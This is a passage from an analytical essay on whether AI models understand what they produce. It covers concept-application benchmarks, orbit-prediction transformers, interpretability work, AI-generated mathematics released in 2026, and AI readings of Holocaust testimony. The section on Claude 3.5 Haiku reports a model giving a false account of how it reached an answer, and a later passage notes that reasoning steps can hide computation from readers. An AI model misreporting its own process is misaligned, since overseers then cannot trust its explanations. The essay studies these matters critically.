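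The two automated tests give different models the worst scores. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had the highest incoherence scores but two of the three lowest failure rates in the grading test, while o3-mini was almost perfectly coherent but did worse than either of them at grading. If both tests measured how well a model grasps concepts, we would expect them to rank the models in a similar order. They probably measure narrower skills, such as giving a counterexample when asked for one or noticing a small error in a long answer.

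### What newer models get wrong

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and nobody appears to have published results for their successors on the same benchmark, so it is unknown whether the newer models fail at similar rates. Other researchers have found related gaps between knowing a concept and using it, including some in models from 2026.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which models had to tell correct definitions from falsified ones. For 69 falsified definitions, every model missed the error. One of these left out the words "between the user and the system", so it also covered interactions between two systems. In 78 other cases, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 accepted a false definition when reasoning step by step, although at least one model had rejected it without such reasoning. According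 to the paper, a model with broad background knowledge fills in what the faulty definition leaves out and so overlooks the omission. This differs from a potemkin because the model seems to have the right concept but fails to compare the text with it. Careful human readers also correct faulty sentences without noticing.

The gap between reciting a concept and applying it is clearer in mathematics. *CORE* (2025) reports that when a model failed an exercise and was then asked to describe the concept involved, such as linear independence, it usually did so correctly and completely. In one exercise, swapping the numerator and the denominator should have changed the answer, but the model went on reasoning as if nothing had changed.

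Some of these failures disappear with help. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares questions about what a character knows with questions that require using that knowledge. A reader might be told that a carton of milk has gone sour and that Mary hasn't opened it, then be asked either whether Mary knows the milk is sour or what she will do. Models often did better on the first kind, though the gap varied widely by model and task. Extra context or further training closed part of the gap. A student who solves a problem after a hint has some grasp of the concept, but less than one who doesn't need the hint.

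*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tests models on physics in imaginary worlds, where memorising a textbook helps less. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. The sample is small, but the errors followed a pattern. GPT-5.5 failed the same component in all three of its unsuccessful trials, and Claude failed a different component in both of its unsuccessful trials. If a model's misunderstandings are this regular, an examiner could learn what they are and write keystone questions for that model, much as teachers do for pupils, though the questions might have to change with every new model.

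### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A physical theory offers a cleaner test than haikus, since nobody disputes the right answer. In the 17th century, the German astronomer Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, and he could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

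F = G m₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a system trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law, which also applies to problems unrelated to predicting orbits.

Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network most language models use, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model had 109 million parameters. The training data contained no text, only the positions of planets at regular intervals, and the model learned to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

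The researchers then trained it a little further on some of the true forces and had it predict the rest. A system that had already organised its data by mass, distance and velocity should need only a few examples, but this one predicted the forces badly. The researchers next used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the system's predictions. It found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. As a check, the researchers ran the same search on predictions from a very simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and it recovered Newton's law all five times.

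The same paper suggests how a network can predict well despite a poor grasp of what it is predicting. The researchers also trained networks on Othello, a board game played with tiles on 64 squares. The moves these networks rated most likely were legal more than 99 per cent of the time. But when the researchers trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong, and the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Predicting the next move requires only enough information about the board to determine which moves are legal, and the network seemed to have learned little more than that.

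Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and his co-authors had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network began training with no information about which bins were next to each other. By the end of training it had learned this only partly, and it couldn't calculate the distance between planets without placing them correctly.

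Liu and his co-authors entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added random noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal states almost exactly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they could read the force almost exactly (about 0.999), but the dimensions of the ellipse less well. In their terms, the first network had learned Kepler's model and the second Newton's.

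It makes sense that two positions favour Newton. For a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms only continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The network already has both positions, so the acceleration is all it has left to learn. Liu and colleagues therefore did much of Newton's work for it when they chose the number two. They also gave every sun the same mass, whereas the earlier simulations varied it, and two positions are not enough to tell a heavy sun from a light one.

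So the original network failed to learn Newton's law even though a transformer can represent it. The law appeared only after physicists had built a strong hint into the set-up. The network that fitted ellipses also made more accurate long-range predictions. Someone judging by predictions alone would have rated it higher, but would have been wrong to conclude that it had found the law of gravity. It had still learned something true about orbits, as Kepler had before that law was known.

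Neither network was a language model. In a small additional experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the missing values. The prompt didn't say that these values were forces, though a physicist might have guessed. Most of the results were poor. The models were trained on a great deal of physics, so this may be another case of learning a law without applying it, but the experiment doesn't show how they would have done if they had been told what the values were.

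### Matching people's ratings of the news

When no law of nature determines the correct answer, a model's answers are usually judged by whether they agree with people's. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had three models rate 2,302 news outlets as reliable or unreliable from the text of their home pages. They compared the ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites by fixed criteria such as transparency. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the outlets it considers unreliable. They agreed with it less often on the reliable outlets, a third of which GPT-4o mini rated unreliable.

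All three models were more likely to mistakenly mark down a reliable outlet if it leaned to the right. When the researchers asked which words on the page had decided the rating, the lists for unreliable outlets included "trump", "deep state" and "fake news". A rater who distrusted any page that mentioned Donald Trump would agree with NewsGuard quite often but would be unfair to some careful conservative newspapers. The models can't have been that crude, though, since "politics" appeared often in the lists for both reliable and unreliable outlets.

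Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers, describes in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026) how fifty ordinary people and six models rated news sources and justified their ratings. The models often reached conclusions similar to the people's, but Quattrociocchi reports that people appealed to facts, past events and experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language. He and his colleagues fear the result will be what they call "epistemia," in which an observer can no longer tell simulated knowledge from real knowledge and takes fluent text as a sign of truth.

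The experiment doesn't show that this happens, because epistemia affects observers and the people in the experiment were raters. Testing for it would require showing readers justifications from both people and models, then finding out which ones they believe and whether learning the source changes their minds. The similar ratings show at most that readers who saw only the ratings might have trouble telling the people's from the models'.

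Quattrociocchi's claim about how the models reach their ratings has a different weakness. He infers it largely from the justifications they generate, and a model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer. He also writes that a model cannot check its output against the world. That is true of a model given only a home page, but Loru and colleagues also built a version in which models could retrieve outside information before deciding.

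### Two routes to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a clear case of such a mismatch. The researchers traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to its answers. When it added 36 and 59, it used two routes at once. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95.

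The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens. This method works for 36 and 59, and the model's training text must contain many descriptions of it, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it.

The mismatch makes a model's explanations, including the justifications in the news experiment, poor evidence of how it works. But the model may still grasp addition, since the method it actually used is sound and it was not just recalling that 36 + 59 is 95. Lindsey and his co-authors found that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in other settings, such as when the model predicted the year of a journal article from the volume number. Using one piece of arithmetic in such different contexts is part of grasping a concept. This evidence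 is limited because the researchers traced these routes in a simplified replacement that only approximates the original network.

Other studies have found internal states that correspond to things outside the text. Liu and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark recovered a map of the world from a language model's vectors. Such a map suggests that the model has organised place names by location, although it was trained on words. But Vafa and colleagues warn that researchers can often read several things from the same vectors, and that finding something there doesn't show that the model uses it. A map is stronger evidence if changing it also changes the model's answers about which of two cities is further north.

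### Reasoning without understanding

Many recent models generate a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that these models really reason, even though they don't understand what they are reasoning about. They define reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and they think this can be purely a matter of behaviour. On their view, a system that solves a problem by imitating someone thinking it through has reasoned.

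Quattrociocchi takes the opposite view, that a simulation is never the thing simulated. But as with Searle's rainstorm, that depends on what is being simulated, and reasoning is more like calculation than like rain. If each step is valid, the conclusion follows from the premises no matter what produced the steps.

There is also evidence that the intermediate steps help models reach their answers. Kempt and Lavie cite a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that transformers which generate such steps can solve a larger class of problems than those which answer at once. A model can also find and correct an error in an earlier step. But the wording of the steps may matter less than it seems to. Kempt and Lavie mention experiments by Jacob Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler tokens helped as much as written reasoning did. In those cases, the model benefited from additional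 computation that a reader could not have learned about from the steps. The study of software definitions found the opposite problem, in which a model identified the error in its written reasoning but accepted the definition anyway.

Kempt and Lavie concede that simulated reasoning is brittle. It lacks common sense, and one wrong step can spoil everything that follows. Grasping a concept requires applying it consistently, and even if a model has reasoned its way to a correct answer, as they claim, it might fail if someone changed the numbers or the wording.

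They also point out that people are similar. When people explain their thinking, they may only be putting into words something their neurons did without words, and they often use shortcuts whose principles they have never grasped. A practised cashier may see at once that 36 and 59 make 95, then describe carrying the 1 because that is how she learned to explain addition. Nobody would conclude from this that she can't add, so the model's false account of its own method isn't enough to show that it doesn't understand addition either.

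But the comparison does not show that the model understands. Many pupils can divide by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying, and some of them don't know why this works. To find out whether a pupil understands the rule, a teacher can ask how many quarter-metre pieces can be cut from a three-metre plank, and then ask the pupil to make up another problem that the same calculation solves. If the pupil can't do this, his answers to the exercises are still right, and he can safely rely on the rule because his teacher, or at least the textbook's author, knows why it works.

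## Correct results that no person understands

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough for any flat map on which neighbouring countries must have different colours. Anyone can understand the statement, and mathematicians no longer doubt it. But a computer did part of the proof, and nobody could go through all of its work. That left nobody to ask about that part, whereas a pupil who doesn't know why a rule works can ask someone who does.

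### A proof that nobody can survey

Appel and Haken argued by contradiction. If some maps need five colours, at least one of them has the fewest countries. They listed nearly two thousand arrangements of countries and showed that any such smallest map must contain at least one of these arrangements. The computer then confirmed that none of them can occur in a smallest map, because in each case one could replace the arrangement with something smaller, colour the new map with four colours and adapt that colouring to the original. So no map needs five colours. A reader can follow this plan in a few minutes without learning why every case works out.

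In 1979, the American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem was a proof at all. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could read and check all of it. Tymoczko imagined a community that starts accepting theorems because a brilliant mathematician called Simon says he has proved them, and he thought appealing to a computer was similar. He did not reject the theorem, but he concluded that anyone who accepts it relies partly on evidence that a machine worked properly, as in an experiment, and has therefore changed what counts as a proof.

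The change may be smaller than he thought. A person checking a long handwritten proof also relies on her notes and memory, as Leibniz observed of all long reasoning. Haken had never expected people to read the computer's steps. According to Alexander Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Haken told a congress in Helsinki that a computer could print the formal proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" In 2005, Georges Gonthier used a proof checker to verify a later version of the whole argument, including the parts people had done by hand. This removed most of the remaining doubt about whether the theorem was true, but it didn't help anyone see why it was true.

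In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the American mathematician William Thurston attributed the controversy to a desire to understand the proof as well as to know the result. He thought it had little to do with whether the theorem was true. He held that mathematicians try to help people understand and think about mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. His early work on foliations, which divide a space into layers, had helped convince him. He quickly proved a series of results, and other mathematicians began to leave the field. He came to believe that his papers had given them theorems but not the way of thinking behind them. In his next subject, he put much more effort into sharing his way of thinking, and other people built on it.

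If Thurston was right, a correct theorem that nobody understands is unfinished work. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that if correctness is enough to give a proof its value as knowledge, a machine that reliably generates correct proofs also generates that value, but that otherwise it is much less clear what such a machine can achieve.

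### The manuscripts of October 2026

The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 has 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean. Gamburd reports that about ten thousand software agents produced it in 88 hours, and that soon after the announcement nobody had publicly claimed to have read it all. He contrasts it with related work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who also had help from machines. Buckmaster could explain their main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. So Gamburd is worried about proofs that no person can explain, rather than about mathematicians using machines.

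On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. OpenAI reported in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that each result used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing.

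The announcement mentions Lean versions of "many of the proofs" but gives no number. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports Lean versions for about 42 per cent of the main results, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure in late November. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 156 of those results have Lean versions. Other people can rerun the Lean checks, but a check doesn't establish that the formal statement is the intended one.

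It is less clear how many of the other results are right, and nobody seems to have published a count of the manuscripts that independent mathematicians have verified. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised fourteen more. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but that the group had not endorsed the findings.

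Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven of them notable and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some contain possibly serious errors.

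Many mathematicians have struggled to read these papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, however, thought the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that, had he received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, about forty pages long, overwhelming.

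Much of this may be a matter of bad writing. A proof can be hard to follow because its author left out the explanation, or because no explanation is short enough for a person to take in, and an editor who gives up early can't tell which. People edited the manuscript about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, to make it more readable. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the result would have won a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. He evidently understood what it claimed and why it mattered, whether or not he had followed the proof.

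Gamburd expects machines to produce proofs too long and tangled for anyone to follow in a lifetime, but he presumes that people can still read the 166 pages from September. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) also leaves open whether machines' discoveries will continue to use concepts that people can readily grasp. So far, there are results that nobody has understood, but no evidence that they are impossible for people to understand.

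### What knowing why adds

A week before the Navier–Stokes announcement, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt argued in Li and Litt's podcast episode *Daniel Litt* (2026) that current models are good at long calculations, combining known methods and searching through huge numbers of possibilities. He said they are weaker at intuition, developing theories and seeing which questions are worth asking. Ten pages of algebra can be correct in every line without showing the reader why the answer came out as it did, or whether a slightly different problem would have the same answer.

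Much simpler mathematics shows the difference between knowing that a result is correct and understanding why. The first ten odd numbers add up to 100, the first eleven to 121, and in general the first n add up to n². Someone could learn this rule from a table and use it for years without knowing why it holds. Counters arranged in squares show why. One counter is a one-by-one square, adding three makes it two-by-two, and adding five more makes it three-by-three. Each odd number after 1 is the number of counters in the L-shaped border that turns one square into the next.

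The picture also helps with problems that the rule for odd numbers doesn't cover, such as adding 1, 8, 16 and 24. A person who has seen the counters may think of borders that go all the way round a square. The running totals are then 1, 9, 25 and 49. If a program continues the original list with 30, she can tell that it has made a mistake, because the next border needs 32 counters. She can explain this to a child. She may also wonder which layers turn one cube into the next, and find that 1, 7, 19 and 37 add up to 64.

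In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) propose that people value understanding because they have to decide whom to rely on and whom to learn from, and that the concept developed to help them do so. People usually see only a small part of what someone has done, often under routine conditions. Asking for an explanation or posing a what-if question is quicker than assembling a record of that person's successes, and it is a better guide to how they will handle unfamiliar cases. Even the mistakes of someone who understands tend to follow a pattern, so other people can anticipate them.

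They define understanding a domain as having a mental model of its structure that helps one to predict and compress information about it. Prediction makes compression possible because anything one can work out doesn't need to be stored. If L is the length of a description in bits, a model M compresses data D when

L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D)

Here L(D | M) is the length of the information about D that the model leaves out. For a table of the sums of odd numbers, the rule n² leaves out almost nothing, so it compresses the table very well. The counters take slightly longer to describe, but they also account for the rings and the cubes. Queloz and Beckmann count a model as deeper if it applies to a wider range of data, which explains why the person with the counters understands more than the person with only the rule.

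A short description is not enough for understanding, though. Most of mathematics follows from a small set of axioms, but nobody can look at those axioms and see that every map needs at most four colours. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a similar case in logic. One can define "and", "or" and "not" using a single symbol, ↑, which means "not both", but then "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B). The vocabulary is smaller, but ordinary reasoning becomes longer and harder to follow.

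People have limited memories and have to explain themselves to one another, so they need models that they can use, show to others and teach. Queloz and Beckmann express this goal as minimising L(D_future | M) + λL(M), where λ is the weight given to keeping the model simple. People have reason to set λ high. A system trained only for accuracy has much less need for simplicity, and Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complex to communicate. Gamburd expects something similar in mathematics, because a proof checker rewards an unreadable proof as much as a readable one.

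A new proof used to be good evidence that its author understood the subject, since there was hardly any other way to produce one. Moradifam (2026) points out in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* that people can now produce correct mathematics at scale without going through the process that normally generates understanding. A correct paper therefore no longer shows that its named author could answer questions about it.

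### Whether a machine could supply the benefits

Under Queloz and Beckmann's definition, a machine could understand something that no person does. The previous section discusses whether current models do, but mathematicians could get some of the benefits of such understanding either way. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem still holds under a weaker assumption can ask a model. If the model generates a proof that Lean accepts, and the formal statement matches her question, she doesn't need to know how well the model handles other problems. Trust in the model therefore matters less here than in medicine, where no program can check a diagnosis line by line.

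It matters more when a model finds no proof, or one that nobody has formalised. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. The list would help mathematicians judge the limits of what the model can do.

Machines can also find errors. A proof checker is better than a person at catching a wrong sign, and the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean versions, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*. Chatbots are less dependable reviewers. Bastounis and colleagues report that ChatGPT's output agreed with them that a lemma in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did not match the Lean code. But when Lee asked a different version about the October manuscripts, its answer called at least one of the best-known results, which another OpenAI model had produced, "a serious hallucination". Without a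 formal proof, someone who understands the subject has to decide which model is right.

Machines may already be choosing questions too. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the problems, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's question about this. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* grants that a system could pose conjectures of the right form, but says that questions must come from mathematicians who want to extend existing knowledge. This seems too strict, because a question can be fruitful whoever asks it. But people can find out how fruitful it was only if they understand the answer well enough to see what it leads to.

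Teaching is the only benefit that a machine can't provide unless people understand something, because a lesson succeeds only if the student learns. A model might explain theorems better than most professors do, but the student still has to understand them herself. If the aim of mathematics is human understanding, as Thurston thought, a machine's understanding can help people towards that aim but can't replace their own.

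### Using a result before anyone can explain it

People rely on many things without knowing why they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Patients would have been worse off if doctors had waited for an explanation.

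A theorem is in one respect safer to use without an explanation than a drug, because a proved theorem holds in every case that meets its conditions, while a drug that has helped ten thousand patients may harm the next one. Someone who has the right statement and a sound check can therefore rely on the theorem without knowing why it is true. This argument is strongest for algorithms, which anyone can run without knowing why they work. One of the October manuscripts claims a faster method for multiplying matrices, the tables of numbers used in much of modern computing, but Mowshowitz quotes a comment that nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice.

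The argument is weaker for results like the four-colour theorem, because mapmakers did not need it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether four colours were always enough and why, and Appel and Haken answered only the first question. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) accepts that many recent machine results are correct, but argues that good proofs do more than settle a question, because they also reveal connections and introduce ideas that lead to further discoveries.

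Explanations can come later, and machines may help to write them. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. A committee of five physicists initially kept the 1,147-page proof private because they wanted to be convinced that it was correct. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* reports that within hours of the committee releasing the Lean code, other groups started using AI agents to write their own explanations. The post also argues that OpenAI misdescribed the result, because the official statement of the prize problem excludes existence proofs of this kind. A reader might not learn that even from a clear and accurate explanation of the code.

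An explanation of a theorem doesn't have to describe how the model found the proof. Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which was false, but carrying the 1 does explain why the answer is 95. The explanation does have to be sound, and this is a problem for the Navier–Stokes result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI, faced with differences between its paper and its Lean code, said its models might have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked a different proof from the one in the paper that people are trying to understand.

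Readers also need a way to tell whether an explanation has worked, since a fluent text can make them feel they understand when they don't. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for theories in physics. Scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. A similar test could work here. OpenAI's result concerns a fluid with a smooth external force acting on it, so one could ask readers how the argument would have to change without the force. Readers who could say which steps depend on the force would have learned more than that the theorem is true.

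A good explanation may never come. In 1997, four mathematicians cut the list for the four-colour theorem to 633 arrangements, but they still needed a computer to check them. Developers could reward models for writing proofs that people can follow, which would amount to raising λ. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) warns that administrators and funding bodies may instead decide that human comprehension is no longer worth paying for once machines can generate and check proofs. Mathematicians left the study of foliations even though Thurston was still there to explain his results. If they leave a subject because a machine has answered its main questions, few people may remain who can judge the machine's explanations.

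## What interpretation adds to getting the facts right

A mathematician can check an explanation of a theorem against the proof, but there is no proof of what an event meant to the person who lived through it. Burzlaff (2026), in *The gap between facts and understanding*, describes a case from his seminar on Holocaust testimony at Cornell University. A survivor tells an interviewer about meeting her brother inside Auschwitz. A generative tool given the transcript flagged the moment as emotionally significant and described it as a reunion that must have comforted her. A student who had watched the video knew that the survivor had seen her brother on his way to the gas chambers.

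Burzlaff, a historian, concludes that the tool got the fact right but the meaning "catastrophically wrong". The output would then be correct in the same way as the executor's equal shares, which missed what the matter meant to the person concerned. Whether the case shows this depends on what information the tool had.

### What the transcript left out

Burzlaff's students watch recorded interviews from archives such as the USC Shoah Foundation's. They upload the transcripts to generative tools, using prompts the class wrote together, and compare the output with what they saw. So the student had the survivor's voice, face and gestures as well as the words given to the tool. Burzlaff doesn't quote the transcript or say whether it mentioned the gas chambers.

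If the transcript said that someone was walking to a gas chamber, the tool had the decisive information and failed to connect it with the meeting, which would be a failure of understanding. If it didn't, anyone who had only the transcript could have made the same mistake. The survivor probably said it in words, because it is hard to convey by a look or a pause. But Burzlaff attributes the student's knowledge to the video, and he designed the course around the difference between video and transcript. Giving the transcript to a student who hadn't seen the video would help settle the question, but the course requires everyone to watch the video first.

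In either case, what happened to the brother is a fact, and the tool missed it, so this is not a clear example of getting all the facts right and the meaning wrong. The tool also went beyond the facts it had, since "must have" is stronger than a meeting between siblings can support. A careful reader who knew only that the meeting took place in Auschwitz would have hesitated to call it a comfort.

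In another case from Burzlaff's work, a student objected when a tool described a survivor's tone as flat and detached, because she had seen the hand gestures and facial expressions that went with it. This was more clearly a problem of missing input, some of which software can supply. The Times of Israel reports that Todd Presner, a professor at UCLA, has published visualisations of the vocal tones and cadences in survivors' recorded testimonies.

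The failure was different in the testimony of Luisa D., who fled into the Polish forests in 1942, when she was seven. ScienceBlog's *Why ChatGPT Can’t Handle Holocaust Stories* describes how Burzlaff gave ChatGPT five testimonies recorded in 1995, including hers. Once, when Luisa was desperately thirsty, her mother cut her own finger with a stone and spread the blood on the child's lips. ChatGPT's summary left this out, though its importance is clear without a video. Every sentence in the summary could still have been true. Summaries have to omit most of their source, but a thoughtful reader would have kept this detail.

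Five testimonies and one historian's opinion can't show how often this happens, or how often people would do the same in a summary of equal length. The tools also detected some telling details, such as one survivor's habit of saying "no question about it" at moments of intense recall, which Burzlaff thinks a listener might feel without being able to name.

### From Dilthey to Gadamer

Hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, began with the reading of the Bible and the classics. According to Razeghi's *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026), the German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher extended it to everything people say or write, and Wilhelm Dilthey then made it the method of the human sciences.

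Dilthey held that natural scientists explain an event by its causes, while historians try to understand the experience that people express in what they say, make and do. Burzlaff mentions the silence before a survivor speaks a name. A psychologist might explain the silence by the time it takes to retrieve a distant memory, but a historian wants to know whether the survivor is unsure of the name or can hardly bear to say it.

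In Dilthey's account, someone has an experience and expresses it in a form other people can perceive, such as a text, a gesture or an institution. An interpreter then works back from the expression to re-experience what it expresses, using the language and customs they share. A language model seems to fall short because it has no experiences of its own. But Burzlaff's students, who have never been in a concentration camp, also have to start from much smaller fears and losses, so the theory needs to say how much experience is enough.

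Explaining and understanding can also work together. The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur held that an interpreter explains how a text is organised and uses that explanation to understand what it says. The tool that found the repeated "no question about it" contributed to the explanation, but somebody still had to ask why the survivor used the phrase when she did.

Interpreters face what looks like a vicious circle. They need the whole text to understand a sentence, but they can learn what the whole is about only from its sentences. They get around this by guessing and then revising the guess, a back-and-forth called the hermeneutic circle. A reader forms an idea of the whole from the title or the first few lines, reads the next part with that idea in mind, and changes the idea if that part doesn't fit. She may then have to reread the opening.

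In *Truth and Method* (1960), Hans-Georg Gadamer asked where a reader's first guess comes from. He held that everyone reads from within a horizon, the range of things a person can notice and ask about from her place in history. Her horizon includes prejudices, by which Gadamer meant judgements made in advance. Some are mistaken, but without any she wouldn't know what to look for. Many come from tradition, which includes earlier readings of the same text. Someone who reads *Huckleberry Finn* today, for example, starts from a different horizon than an American reader of the 1880s did. Gadamer called successful understanding a fusion of horizons. The reader stays within her own horizon, but reading the text tests it and may widen it.

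Gadamer also thought that understanding includes application, which means working out how a text bears on the reader's situation. A preacher has to work out what a passage means for a particular congregation, and a judge has to work out what a statute requires in a particular case. In Gadamer's view, they haven't fully understood the text until they can see how it bears on that situation, so they don't settle its meaning first and apply it afterward.

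### Two sentences from Krakow

Samuel W., who gave his testimony in Krakow, received 25 lashes as punishment in a concentration camp. ScienceBlog quotes him as saying, "I did not groan, not even once," and then, "Even the German officer liked that and praised me in German afterwards." An accurate summary would be that a prisoner took 25 lashes without groaning and that an officer praised him for it.

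The first sentence, taken alone, suggests a story about courage. A reader who expects the whole story to be about courage takes "not even once" as a count, meaning that he had 25 occasions to give in and never did.

The second sentence makes this harder to maintain. If Samuel W. kept silent out of defiance, his defiance pleased the officer. The story may be about a place where a prisoner's self-control entertained his captors. Or Samuel W. may still be proud of his silence and mention the praise because even an enemy had to admire him.

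The word "even" supports the reading of pride, because it singles out the officer as the last person one would expect to be impressed. "In German" is more puzzling, since listeners would assume that a German officer spoke German. Samuel W. may have included it because it mattered to him that the officer had spoken to him directly, or simply because he remembered it.

Two sentences are too few to decide between the two readings, so an interpreter has to consider the rest of the testimony. If he also told stories about outwitting the guards, pride would be more plausible. If he said that he had learned to show nothing and could never unlearn it, the bleaker reading would be more plausible. According to ScienceBlog, he recalled the beating without visible emotion, which fits both. Some readings are wrong, though. Nobody could maintain that the lashes didn't hurt, because then his silence would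 have been unremarkable.

A present-day reader may read these lines through the concept of trauma and look for hidden damage. One of the class's prompts is about what becomes harder to see when a tool interprets testimony through that concept, which here could be the pride.

Suppose a museum curator has to write a caption for the recording. "An officer praises a prisoner's endurance" would be true, but it would make the officer's approval the point of the story, and some visitors might take it for a moment of decency. A curator who understood the passage would see this problem, but she would still have to decide what visitors should learn from the passage, and she couldn't settle that by learning more facts about the beating.

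A language model can probably produce most of these readings if asked, because people have interpreted such testimonies for decades and much of what they wrote is likely to be in the training text. It is harder to say what status the readings have when a program generates them.

### Readings that somebody has to take up

Behrooz Razeghi, a computer scientist at Harvard, calls model-generated interpretations candidate readings. They are proposals that people can rely on as interpretations only after someone examines them, adopts or changes them, and takes responsibility for the result. He asks how people should organise their work with models when a reading needs reasons behind it, as in scholarship, education and law, rather than whether models understand.

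He calls the characteristic mistake interpretive misplacement, which happens when people treat a generated reading as the settled meaning of a text. The reading comes without a statement of its sources and assumptions, other defensible readings, or references to the passages that support it. Even if every sentence is plausible, a reader can't tell what the interpretation commits her to or why she should prefer it. In the small example of the comforting reunion, a student who hadn't seen the video would have received one confidently stated reading, with no sign that it was a guess.

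Razeghi proposes six criteria for judging how well people and a tool have interpreted something together. He also calls the fifth limitation-signalling.

| Criterion | What it requires | What it would mean for the reunion |
|---|---|---|
| Part–whole integrity | Each claim is faithful to its passage, and the reading preserves the structure of the whole | The meeting has to fit whatever else the survivor says about her brother |
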